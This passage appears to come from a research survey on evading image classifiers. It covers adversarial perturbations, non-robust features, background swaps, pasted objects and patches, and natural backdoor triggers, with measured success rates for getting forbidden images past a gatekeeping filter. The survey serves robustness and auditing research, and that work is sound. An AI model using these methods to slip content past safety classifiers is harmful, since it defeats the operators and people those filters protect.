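Guessing without using the defender's model has another disadvantage for the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any such procedure produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender who collects samples can train against it. A perturbation attack that is recomputed against each updated model doesn't produce a fixed distribution.

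An attack *transfers* when it is found on one model and also works on another. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used PGD to push images towards a chosen wrong category on one network, then tried them on a newly trained network. The new network also gave that category for 52.1 percent of the images under a p = ∞ limit and 82.5 percent under a p = 2 limit. The attacker had an advantage because both networks had the same design and the same task, sorting the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. A shortcut attack should transfer wherever models have learned the same correlation. That is more likely for a correlation that exists in the world, such as cows and grass, than for one that exists only in a single collection, such as a photographer's signature.

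A human reviewer who saw the image would recognise the forbidden content in either case, but a shortcut attack may also reveal why the classifier missed it. A successfully perturbed image looks like the original, so the reviewer has no visible clue. A pasted logo or an incongruous background is visible, and after seeing several the reviewer may work out the pattern. But if the attacker took the photograph somewhere else, there is no sign of editing to find. A large physical change also tends to survive resizing and different lighting, which Gilmer and colleagues describe as hard to achieve with a subtle change.

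### Non-robust features

If the changes are invisible, it is not obvious why they should transfer between networks at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain this by arguing that perturbations exploit real patterns in the data that people cannot see. For a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if, for some ρ above 0,

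E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images. In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if, for some γ above 0,

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over all the changes δ that the attacker is allowed to make. A *non-robust feature*, in the sense that matters here, is useful but loses its agreement with the label under the worst allowed change. Suppose a faint texture makes certain pixels 0.01 brighter in one class and 0.01 darker in the other. It predicts the label, but an attacker who may change each pixel by 4/255, or about 0.016, can reverse it.

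To test whether such features predict labels, the researchers built a training set that looked completely mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a standard network assigned it to another category, then labelled it with that category. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

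When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. In a harder version, all images in a category received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7 percent. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information that holds for new images from the same source.

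Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, which also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Of five network designs trained on the apparently mislabelled images, those that learned more from the images were also more vulnerable to perturbations computed on the original network.

Nakkiran showed that useful features do not explain every perturbation. Nakkiran's method pushed an image towards the wrong category on one network while keeping ten other networks correct. The resulting images fooled the original network 98.6 percent of the time but a new one only 0.8 percent of the time, because the perturbations exploited quirks of a single network. Repeating the mislabelling experiment with these images gave 2.5 percent accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 23.7 percent for PGD images under the same p = ∞ limit. Ilyas and colleagues replied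 that they had never claimed that all perturbations come from useful features, and that the result strengthened the link between such features and transfer. The two findings are compatible, and the kind of perturbation an attacker finds depends on the search method.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks that could learn only from non-robust features reached 59 percent accuracy on tissue samples and 82 percent on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 11 and 50 percent. They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to discourage reliance on such features. On retinal scans, ordinary training was more accurate on clean images (83 percent versus 73) but much less accurate after blurring, compression and similar changes (28 percent versus 61). The images were only 32 by 32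 pixels and the changes were artificial, so the size of the gap may differ in clinical practice.

### How they differ from shortcuts

Non-robust features and shortcuts both predict the label on images from the same source, and both can fail on images from elsewhere. A feature is non-robust if a small change to the pixels can reverse it, whereas it is a shortcut if it predicts the label but is not what makes the label true.

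The grass behind a cow is a shortcut, but it is also a robust feature, because changing each pixel by at most 4/255 does not stop it looking like grass. A fine texture in the cow's coat could be non-robust even though it is part of the animal. Training a classifier to ignore fragile patterns therefore does not train it to ignore the grass. Such training can also make the classifier less reliable when images change in other ways, although *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies exceptions when the allowed perturbations are small.

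Whether a feature is robust under the definition by Ilyas and colleagues depends on which changes the attacker may make. If the attacker could replace the background, the grass would no longer be robust either, since it could be swapped for a beach. The definition therefore also covers shortcut attacks, but with a different set of allowed changes. In practice, this set is harder to specify than a norm limit, which takes one line to write down and can be checked by a computer, because no formula reliably identifies all the edits that leave a picture's content intact.

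Some features fit both definitions. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) includes among non-robust features small, highly predictive artefacts of a dataset that are unrelated to its robust features. A barely visible mark left by one camera could be such an artefact. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a shortcut and notes that some researchers use the word for any feature that small perturbations can break. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

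Invisible patterns can also mislead a classifier without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist perturbations. On 4.3 percent of 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures, the standard network was wrong and the resistant one was right. That figure alone is weak evidence about the cause, because any two models disagree on some images. But removing the finest detail corrected the standard network on 31.8 percent of these pictures, which suggests that the detail had been misleading it.

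The researchers then combined the fine detail of these pictures with the coarse structure of others that the network classified correctly. The wrong category carried over in only 0.17 percent of cases. This fine detail works only in the picture it came from, so an attacker could not paste it into other images as they might a logo.

### Visible patches and generated edits

Some attacks use a visible change that the attacker has optimised against a model. One example is an *adversarial patch*, a conspicuous square whose pattern is designed to make the model give a particular answer. The patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but its pattern may mean nothing to a person and need not occur in the training data.

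In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) studied visible patches without optimising them. They trained two networks to decide whether a street scene contained a car. One was a BagNet, which judges each small patch separately and adds up the results, so its evidence is easy to trace. They looked for patches that the BagNet counted as strong evidence for a car but that showed something else, such as dustbins or a kerb. They then copied each patch to other positions in the same picture and tested the other network on the result, using only its outputs. The patches significantly influenced that network's decisions too.

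This patch attack is closer to a shortcut attack than to an imperceptible perturbation, because every patch is an ordinary piece of a photograph. Finding the patches still required a trained model and access to the target's training data. The researchers distinguish shortcuts, which are correlations between meaningful things, from brittle features, which are mostly imperceptible, but they add that the two categories overlap.

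Image generators further blur the distinction between shortcut attacks and imperceptible perturbations. Researchers call an altered image with no norm limit an *unrestricted adversarial example*. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), the usual informal definition also requires that people give the altered image the same label as the original, that the model classifies the original correctly but misclassifies the altered image, and that a person who sees the altered image alone does not notice any modification. A picture with an obviously pasted logo would fail the last condition, although it might still evade the classifier.

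Attackers often make such images with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack, which works backwards from a photograph to the generator's internal representation of it. The attacker adjusts that representation to increase the classifier's loss, with extra terms that preserve the picture's structure, then generates the altered image. Other attacks apply the approach to face recognition by changing a person's make-up. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) also lists methods that bend shapes or alter textures.

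Optimised edits can look like natural changes of style or setting, but the optimiser selects whatever raises the classifier's loss, which may be a shortcut feature, part of the object itself, or an imperceptible pattern in the generated texture. If a picture with a generated beach gets past the classifier, the beach may not be the reason. A researcher can check by replacing the generated beach with one from an ordinary photograph. If the picture still gets past, the classifier is probably responding to the setting, and if it doesn't, the evasion depended on the generated details.

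## Changing the background

A researcher can test how much a classifier relies on the background by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. Both parts are real, so an error comes from the new background or from the pasting, not from an optimised pattern. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) used this method to measure the effect of an average background and of the worst one an attacker could find. Later studies have added smaller objects, generated scenes and newer models.

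### The ImageNet-9 experiment

Xiao and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. An algorithm traced the outline of each object, and the researchers removed test images with badly cut-out objects by hand. They then pasted each object onto the background of another image from the same class, a random class, or the next class on the list.

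The same-class version is a control. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the original background, which could confuse a classifier regardless of the new background. The same-class and random-class images both have these flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of the background's class.

The results for one of the networks, a ResNet-50, show why the control matters. The researchers trained it on a larger version of the dataset with about four times as many images. It correctly classified 96.3 percent of the original test images, 89.9 percent of the same-class composites, 75.6 percent of the random-class ones and 71.2 percent of the next-class ones. Accuracy was 20.7 points lower on the random-class composites than on the originals, but 6.4 of those points were lost even when the new background came from the right class. The change of class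 accounts for the other 14.3.

The gap between accuracy with same-class backgrounds and accuracy with random-class backgrounds was 13 to 22 points for five networks trained on the nine classes alone, and 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the smaller gap. Training on more specific categories narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes barely changed it.

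They also covered the objects with black or with copies of the surrounding background. Networks trained only on such images reached about 40 to 50 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the size of the covered area, which roughly indicates the size of the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects, without backgrounds, still scored about 23 percent on the images with the objects covered.

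On ordinary images, the background helps much more often than it hurts. For about 35 percent of the test images, a network trained on the original images classified the original correctly but got it wrong once the object had a random background. The background misled the network on only about 3 percent of the originals.

### Average and worst backgrounds

The gap measures the effect of picking a background at random, but an attacker can look for one that works. Xiao and colleagues measured how often this succeeds using the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted inputs on which the attacker gets the decision they want. They counted an attempt as a success if the network named the class that the background came from.

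At least one background succeeded for 87.5 percent of the objects. The best insect background caused the network to classify up to 52 percent of non-insect objects as insects, and most other insect backgrounds did far worse. If the attacker could choose the insect background separately for each object, the figure rose to 66.55 percent.

These figures assume different amounts of effort. To reach 87.5 percent, an attacker has to try an object on one background after another, see the network's answer each time, and accept any wrong class. With 450 test images per class, the eight wrong classes could supply 3,600 backgrounds. As with the line attack on digits, a ban would cut this search short unless the attacker could run it on a surrogate model.

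Reaching 52 percent takes only one attempt per object, but someone has to find the background first. The researchers chose it after seeing how every insect background had performed, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new objects.

Trying all the other insect backgrounds too raises the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. If the attempts were independent and each had just a 5 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The attempts are evidently far from independent, and no insect background worked for about a third of the objects.

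A real gate could fail more or less often than either figure indicates. The network had to assign each image to one of nine classes, while a gate can block an image on a fairly low score for the forbidden class, which makes evasion harder. But Xiao and colleagues did not count attempts in which the network assigned the image to some third class, and that classification would also get a forbidden image through.

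### Hard settings for unfamiliar models

A background chosen after seeing the results may work only on the network or pictures used to choose it. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested for this with 40 ImageNet classifiers, eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. A pairing gives each kind of object a different kind of background, such as trucks on the sea. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tried that pairing on the other half with new photographs.

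As a control, Li pasted each object back into its own photograph. This caused little net change in accuracy for 14 of the 20 held-out classifiers, and the main result covers only those 14. Their average accuracy fell from 50.3 percent with random pairings to 43.7 percent with the hardest pairing, a drop of 6.6 points (90 percent interval 4.2 to 8.8). A search that used less computation, taking the hardest of only 200 random pairings, lowered accuracy nearly as much, and the data don't show which search was better.

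Most of the fall in accuracy came from a few combinations of object and background. Accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 22.9 points when the background was a building, and on trucks by 13.9 points when it was the sea. Cars were slightly easier to classify on clouds than on a random background. Among pairings without aeroplanes, trucks, buildings or the sea, the hardest lowered accuracy by only 3 points, which was too small and too uncertain to meet Li's standard for transfer.

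General knowledge about where things usually appear is an imperfect guide to which backgrounds will mislead a classifier. The results for trucks fit the idea that unusual settings do the most damage, since the sea appears in only 2 percent of the truck pictures in COCO, the photo collection Li used. But buildings were the worst background for aeroplanes, even though they appear in 37 percent of COCO's aeroplane pictures. The classifiers learned from ImageNet, not COCO, so the proportions in their training data may differ.

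### Small and off-centre objects

In ImageNet, objects fill about half of the picture on average and are usually near the middle. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested what happens when objects are smaller and off-centre. They cut out the rectangle around each object and filled the hole using an image-editing model. They then pasted the rectangle in the centre or top right corner of either its own background or one from a random other class. The full picture was 224 pixels wide, and the pasted objects were 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, covering about 6, 14 or 25 percent of it.

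The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of the five networks they tested. It classified 85.9 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

| Object width | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 84 pixels | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 56 pixels | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

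A random background causes a loss of about 12 points for a large object in the centre and about 39 points for a small one. The small object has less detail, but it has equally little on its own background, so the loss of detail alone cannot explain the difference. More likely, a small object contributes less to the sum that produces the network's score, while the surroundings contribute more. Moving the object to the corner has less effect than shrinking it.

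In a second version of the test, Fatima and colleagues placed nine breeds of dog and a box turtle on backgrounds that strongly suggested another class, such as snorkel, volleyball or canoe. ConvNeXt-Base could often recognise these classes from pictures with the object removed. When the dog or turtle was at its largest and in the centre, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy fell from 83.2 percent on the original backgrounds to 45.4 percent on the misleading ones. When it was at its smallest and in the corner, accuracy fell from 38.6 percent to 1 percent, and the other four networks got every picture wrong.

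Some of these errors would not get an image past a gatekeeping classifier. The network had to name the exact breed from 1,000 categories, so calling a papillon a Chihuahua counted as a mistake, but a filter for all dogs would still have caught it. An evader can also shrink the forbidden content only so far, because other people have to be able to see it. Still, a test set of large, centred objects will underestimate how often a background can change the decision on pictures framed differently.

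### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can produce a new background without the rough edges of a pasted one. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) used one model to outline the object, another to describe the picture, and a diffusion model to fill in everything around the object from a written prompt. They tested seven ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 pictures drawn from a pool that such networks already classified well.

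| Background | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% |
| Generated from a description of the original picture | 91.1% |
| Coloured | 83.4% |
| Textured | 81.6% |
| Optimised to fool a ResNet-50 | 21.7% |

The coloured and textured rows show results for the prompt that lowered accuracy most. A red or heavily textured background does not obviously suggest another class, so much of the drop in accuracy may occur because the background is unusual. A shortcut attack instead adds a familiar sign of the wrong class, though either method could get an image past a gatekeeping classifier.

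The optimised backgrounds lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 98.5 to 2 percent. They also transferred well to the six networks that the optimisation had not used, lowering their accuracy to between 14 and 32 percent. It is less clear whether the scenes themselves caused these drops. Among networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, the more resistant ones did better on the optimised backgrounds, but they still lost much of their accuracy on the coloured and textured ones. This is consistent with the optimised backgrounds working partly through non-robust features.

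Generation can distort a test in other ways. Malik and colleagues compared their pictures with those from LANCE, an earlier editing method that also greatly reduced accuracy. When they masked the backgrounds of the LANCE pictures, accuracy stayed low, which showed that LANCE had damaged the objects too. Their own method could make pictures easier to classify. When the prompt named only the object's class, the average accuracy of seven CLIP models rose from 77.4 to 81.6 percent, possibly because the generator interprets prompts with CLIP's text component.

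### Vision-language models

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, is a *vision-language model*, meaning that it was trained on images paired with text. It can classify images into categories named in words. Its 400 million training pairs are far more varied than ImageNet, so one might expect it to rely less on any particular background.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land. CLIP recognised 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water but 70.1 percent on land, and 99.1 percent of landbirds on land but 90.5 percent on water. A network trained on a narrower set of images can do much worse. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026), Setpal and Liu fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its usual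 habitat. Its accuracy was 98.7 percent on birds in their usual habitat and 41.7 percent on birds in the other one, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

CounterAnimal, a dataset from 2024, uses whole photographs instead of composites. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as covering 45 kinds of animal, with the photographs split by whether the background is common or uncommon for the animal. CLIP models classify the common group fairly well and the uncommon group significantly less well, which the dataset's creators took as evidence that CLIP partly relies on the background.

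Two later papers dispute how much of the difference is due to the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their surroundings and tested the models again. For two large CLIP models, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed, so something else must make the uncommon pictures harder. Animals in unusual places might be farther away or in a different pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes only 7.26 percent of CLIP's failures to the background, and most of the rest to confusion between similar animals. Confusing two kinds of lizard would not affect a gate that had to detect any lizard.

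The Waterbirds composites are stronger evidence of reliance on the background, because the same kinds of bird appear in both settings, but they cover only two broad groups of birds. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to misleading features than linear classifiers were, and that larger versions of CLIP were more robust than smaller ones. Its test included 50 spurious features already known from ImageNet.

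### Do more accurate models rely on backgrounds less?

Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 that more accurate ImageNet networks still learned from backgrounds but tended to be less affected when the background changed. These networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they improved faster on composites, and the accuracy gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds tended to shrink. The gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate of the five networks in their main comparison and 7.8 for the most accurate. Two networks in between had gaps of 11.9 and 6.0, although their ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same.

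Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, extended the comparison to 13 networks from different generations. They placed ImageNet objects on real scenes and textures, and on plain backgrounds such as white, black and random noise. Six of the networks show the range of results:

| Network | Year of design | Original picture | Plain background | Real background | Fall from original to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
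| AlexNet | 2012 | 58.1% | 37.9% | 32.7% | 25.4 points |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 76.3% | 65.1% | 60.2% | 16.1 points |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% | 14.2 points |
| MobileNet V3 | 2019 | 75.8% | 60.9% | 51.5% | 24.3 points |
| ViT-L | 2020 | 81.8% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 18.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2022 | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% | 9.5 points |

The most accurate network loses the least accuracy when the background changes and the least accurate loses the most, but the networks in between don't all follow this pattern. ViT-L loses more than VGG-19, even though it is more accurate on the original pictures. MobileNet V3, a small network for phones, loses almost as much as AlexNet, which is seven years older.

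These drops in accuracy include the effects of cutting and pasting, because ImageNet-BG has no same-class control. Piekarek and Szyc had people rate how well the cutouts preserved the objects in each class. On the best-rated classes, ConvNeXt-L lost 4.9 points instead of 9.5. The plain backgrounds offer another rough control. Replacing a plain background with a real one lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 5.2 points and ConvNeXt-L's by 4.2, so most of ConvNeXt-L's improvement over AlexNet is in coping with a missing background rather than a misleading one. Relative to their accuracy on plain backgrounds, though, AlexNet lost about 14 percent and ConvNeXt-L about 5 percent.

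Averages over hundreds of classes also hide large differences between classes, so an operator whose filter detects one kind of object needs the accuracy for that object. Across all 13 networks, accuracy on volleyballs fell from 93.8 to 19.2 percent on real backgrounds, while accuracy on tractors rose from 71.4 to 83 percent. A volleyball is often a small part of a picture of a match, and *Corner Cases* found that volleyballs were the least centred objects in ImageNet.

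Li also found that the classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy tended to lose the most on the hardest pairing, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on new photographs. Training on more varied data may reduce the loss. Five classifiers trained on more than the standard ImageNet collection lost 4.6 points, while 15 trained on it alone lost 7.2. But five is a small group, and those classifiers may differ from the rest in other ways. In the ObjectCompose tests, EVA-CLIP, an improved version of CLIP, lost 11.6 points on textured backgrounds, compared with 18.6 for CLIP.

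A classifier that is more accurate on ordinary pictures can also rely more on the background. Fatima and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s, one with basic training and one with a modern recipe that cuts up, mixes and distorts the training images. The modern recipe raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.1 to 80.3 percent, but lowered it from 46.6 to 36.4 percent on large objects in the corner of a random background. Hiera, a newer network, was more accurate than another ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures (84.5 against 80.2 percent), but less accurate on large, centred objects with random backgrounds (47.3 against 55.9 percent).

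Models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they handle a changed background. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which presents a new way of training vision-language models, still uses ImageNet-9 to test this. Its model scored close to its competitors on standard tests but lost the least accuracy when the background changed.

More accurate models generally rely less on the background, but accuracy is a poor guide to how much a particular model relies on it. Every network in these comparisons was affected to some degree. In November 2026, Setpal and Liu reported that a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.9 percent on ImageNet to 74.8 percent on ImageNet-BG. They estimated that about 32 percent of the evidence behind its predictions on those pictures came from outside the object.

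Progress against an attacker is harder to judge because these later comparisons mostly use random backgrounds or one fixed kind of background per class, and none repeats the search that found a successful background for 87.5 percent of objects. A model could halve its average loss and still fail on most objects if an attacker could try thousands of backgrounds.

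## Objects and patterns that act as triggers

Someone who can inspect a similar model or its training images can work out which features are worth testing, which is faster than trying thousands of backgrounds. Auditors use such methods to find shortcuts before anyone exploits them, but attackers can use them too. These methods often find an object or pattern that a person could add to a picture without changing anything else.

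### Looking inside a network

A class's score is a weighted sum of the values in a network's second-to-last layer, so a search for triggers can start with those values. Singla and Feizi examined them one at a time. To convey what raised a value, they showed crowd workers the five images that raised it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images that an optimiser had altered to raise the value further. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one picture, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered copy showed that the value responded to the wires.

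These displays require a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because the same optimisation on an ordinary network mostly produces meaningless noise. Ordinary networks still use the features, however. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions of images, the accuracy lost by four standard networks did not differ significantly between spurious and core regions.

That test measures how much a network relies on a feature when the object is present. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for features that can produce the class by themselves. They also replaced single values with combinations. A ResNet-50 has only 2,048 values for 1,000 classes, so one value may respond to different things in different classes.

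For a class k, they list the contribution of every value to the class's score, w_kj · φ_j(x), and call the list ψ_k(x). They subtract the average list for the class's training images, ψ̄_k, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions v_1, v_2 and so on along which the lists vary most. Direction l contributes

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

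to the score, where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The contributions of all the directions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class's score.

A direction often corresponds to a subgroup of the training images. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15 percent of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15 percent. In the earlier method, the five most important single values for this class responded to similar groups of pictures, and none revealed the feeder.

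The researchers start from a plain grey image and let an optimiser change it, within a limit, to make α_l as large as possible, which shows what a direction responds to. For hummingbirds, this produces a feeder without a bird. If the network confidently assigns such an image to the class, the feature alone is probably enough to trigger the class. A researcher inspected ten directions for each ImageNet class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 of the 1,000 classes.

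### Feeders without hummingbirds

A network fooled by a computer-generated feeder might not be fooled by a photograph of one. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore ranked the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection by α_l and checked the top 625 that their robust network assigned to the class. They kept a photograph only if it did not show the class and three ordinary networks also gave the class as their top prediction. The number kept ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car", which the networks associated with graffiti.

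The robust network's confidence is between 0.78 and 0.94 in ten of the pictures that the paper reproduces for "hummingbird". Pictures of eucalyptus and other plants produce "koala" with less confidence, in some cases only 0.36. These figures don't measure how often networks misread feeders in general, because the researchers searched for failures. Feeders are rare in OpenImages, and many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers instead, so the researchers added pictures from the photo site Flickr.

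Most of these errors would be false alarms in a gatekeeping classifier, since the networks predicted something that was absent. Two photographs of bees on a feeder are closer to evasion, because all four networks labeled them "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a category for bees. A gate meant to block bees based on the top prediction would have let both photographs through because of the feeder.

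Some features appear with two classes in the training data, unlike the feeder, which appears only with hummingbirds. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the networks misclassify many fountains as fireboats. Ordinary testing can reveal this kind of error because the test set contains fountains.

### Pasting an object into a picture

The feeder photographs came from a search, so the bees and the feeder were already together. A copy-and-paste test adds the suspected trigger to another picture and compares the classifier's output with its output for the original.

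In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues recorded the internal responses to a million images of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. They arranged similar responses near each other on a map and generated a picture for each part of it. By comparing the parts that supported each of two similar classes, they could guess which additions to an image would change the network's prediction from one class to the other. Part of the map for "great white shark" looked like a baseball, possibly because red stitching resembles a shark's mouth. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top prediction to "great white shark".

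Goh, Cammarata and colleagues did something similar with CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One neuron in the model responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made the model classify it as a piggy bank. Researchers have since searched more systematically for text and logos with such effects.

Both demonstrations changed the top prediction, which a shift in an internal value does not always do. But striking examples show only that a trigger can work. To estimate how often it works, researchers need to paste the same object into many pictures that they did not choose for their results.

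### A stand-in for a hidden model

Outsiders usually cannot see a classifier's intermediate values, but they can use an interpretable stand-in to find candidate triggers. In patch tests by Rosenzweig and colleagues, the stand-in was a BagNet, which scored overlapping patches of 17 by 17 pixels in street scenes of 100 by 160 pixels. A patch became a candidate if its evidence for "car" was in the top 1 percent and the scene's pixel-level labels showed no car in it.

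The researchers tried each candidate at 198 positions. The target was a ResNet-50 that classified 97.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly. It detected a car in 10 percent of the car-free pictures used for the test before the patches were in their new positions, and in 20 percent afterwards. The BagNet's false detection rate rose from 37 to 65 percent, so about a third of the increase carried over to the target.

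The researchers also tried three other kinds of patch to separate the effect of the pasted edges from that of the content. The table gives the average number of positions, out of 198, at which the patch caused the ResNet-50 to make an error.

| Patch | Positions causing an error |
|---|---|
| Shortcut patch | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
| Shortcut patch, filled with its average colour | 8.0 |
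| Shortcut patch, with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

Choosing the patch with the BagNet almost doubled the number of errors compared with choosing at random. Shuffling the patch's pixels removed about three quarters of the effect. Shuffling keeps the colours and leaves an edge around the patch but destroys what the patch shows, so the content mattered. Random patches still caused more than half as many errors as the chosen ones, possibly because they contained weaker cues.

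Location mattered too. Patches had the most effect in the lower left of the picture, where oncoming cars usually appear, and almost none above street level, so an object that works as a trigger in one place may do nothing in another.

All these patches added evidence for "car", and pictures that contained cars kept their correct label. The patches would cause only false alarms in a filter that blocks cars. They would help an attacker only if the filter let images through when it detected a car. Evading a filter that blocks cars would require patches that count as evidence against cars, and the experiment did not include a search for those.

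### Searching the training data alone

If a trigger comes from the training images, a search of those images should find it without examining any model. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, searched ImageNet for patterns with strong links to particular labels. They removed links that could be due to chance, then tested whether the remaining patterns changed models' predictions. They built the patterns without attacking the target model or a surrogate.

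The check for chance is essential in a search this large. Comparing 1,000 candidate patterns with 1,000 classes gives a million pairs. Even if none of the links were real, about 10,000 pairs would pass a test with a 1 percent false positive rate.

Mandal and colleagues found that their patterns moved predictions towards the intended class more specifically than general image damage did. The patterns also worked across architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. However, they mostly shifted scores. According to a summary of the paper on DocShare, a document-sharing site, the intended class rose in the ranking and could enter the top few answers, but did not consistently become the top prediction.

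A shift of this kind can still get an image past a gate if the image's score is already close to the threshold. However, these patterns are directions in the statistics of the images and may not look like objects, so not all of them are practical substitutes for a pasted feeder.

Another way to search for triggers is to use information recorded alongside the images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It gives the example of a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. If someone built a pitch on a military base to disguise it, the classifier might label the base a school.

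To look for such weaknesses, the report compares error rates within one true class y as an attribute Z changes from z′ to z:

ACE = P(error | Z = z, Y = y) − P(error | Z = z′, Y = y)

If a classifier misses 10 percent of bases without a pitch and 35 percent of bases with one, the average causal effect (ACE) of a pitch on the miss rate is 0.25. The difference measures the effect of the pitch only if bases with and without pitches are otherwise alike.

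The researchers applied the measure to a vision transformer that sorted satellite images into about 60 kinds of place and was right 67 percent of the time. For each kind of place, they compared images by region, cloud cover, hour and month. The error rate for military facilities was lower in one band of longitudes than elsewhere, by 15.5 times the standard error of the difference.

A gap of that many standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers tried many bands and reported the one with the largest score. But the figure does not show how large the gap is, because even a small difference can be many standard errors wide when there are enough images. It also does not establish the cause. The calculation assumes that the attributes vary independently, but military facilities in that region may look different. The method is best at producing candidates for a test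 that changes one feature and keeps the rest fixed.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The term *trigger* comes from security research on *backdoor attacks*, in which someone adds a mark, the trigger, to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model behaves normally on images without the mark and outputs the chosen class for images with it. A *naturally occurring trigger* has the same effect on a model even though nobody tampered with its training data.

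*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 315 such triggers in 54 models from trusted sources, with at least one in every model. One patch, which changed 0.9 percent of a picture, made VGG16 give the same chosen answer for 93.8 percent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The trigger in a comparison model with a planted backdoor covered 4.6 percent of the picture.

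Some of these triggers are not shortcuts. The researchers found them by optimisation, using access to the models and a small number of images, and some consist of apparently random pixels. They are more like adversarial patches than everyday objects such as bird feeders. However, the attacker has to compute a patch only once, because it works on many pictures.

Auditors can run the same kind of search using *trigger inversion*, a common way to check a model for planted backdoors, which looks for a small change that sends many pictures to one class. Tao and colleagues tried three existing trigger inversion tools, which found 24, 53 and 65 natural triggers in their collection. All of these triggers were patches, whereas the broader search also covered changes of style and changes spread across the whole picture.

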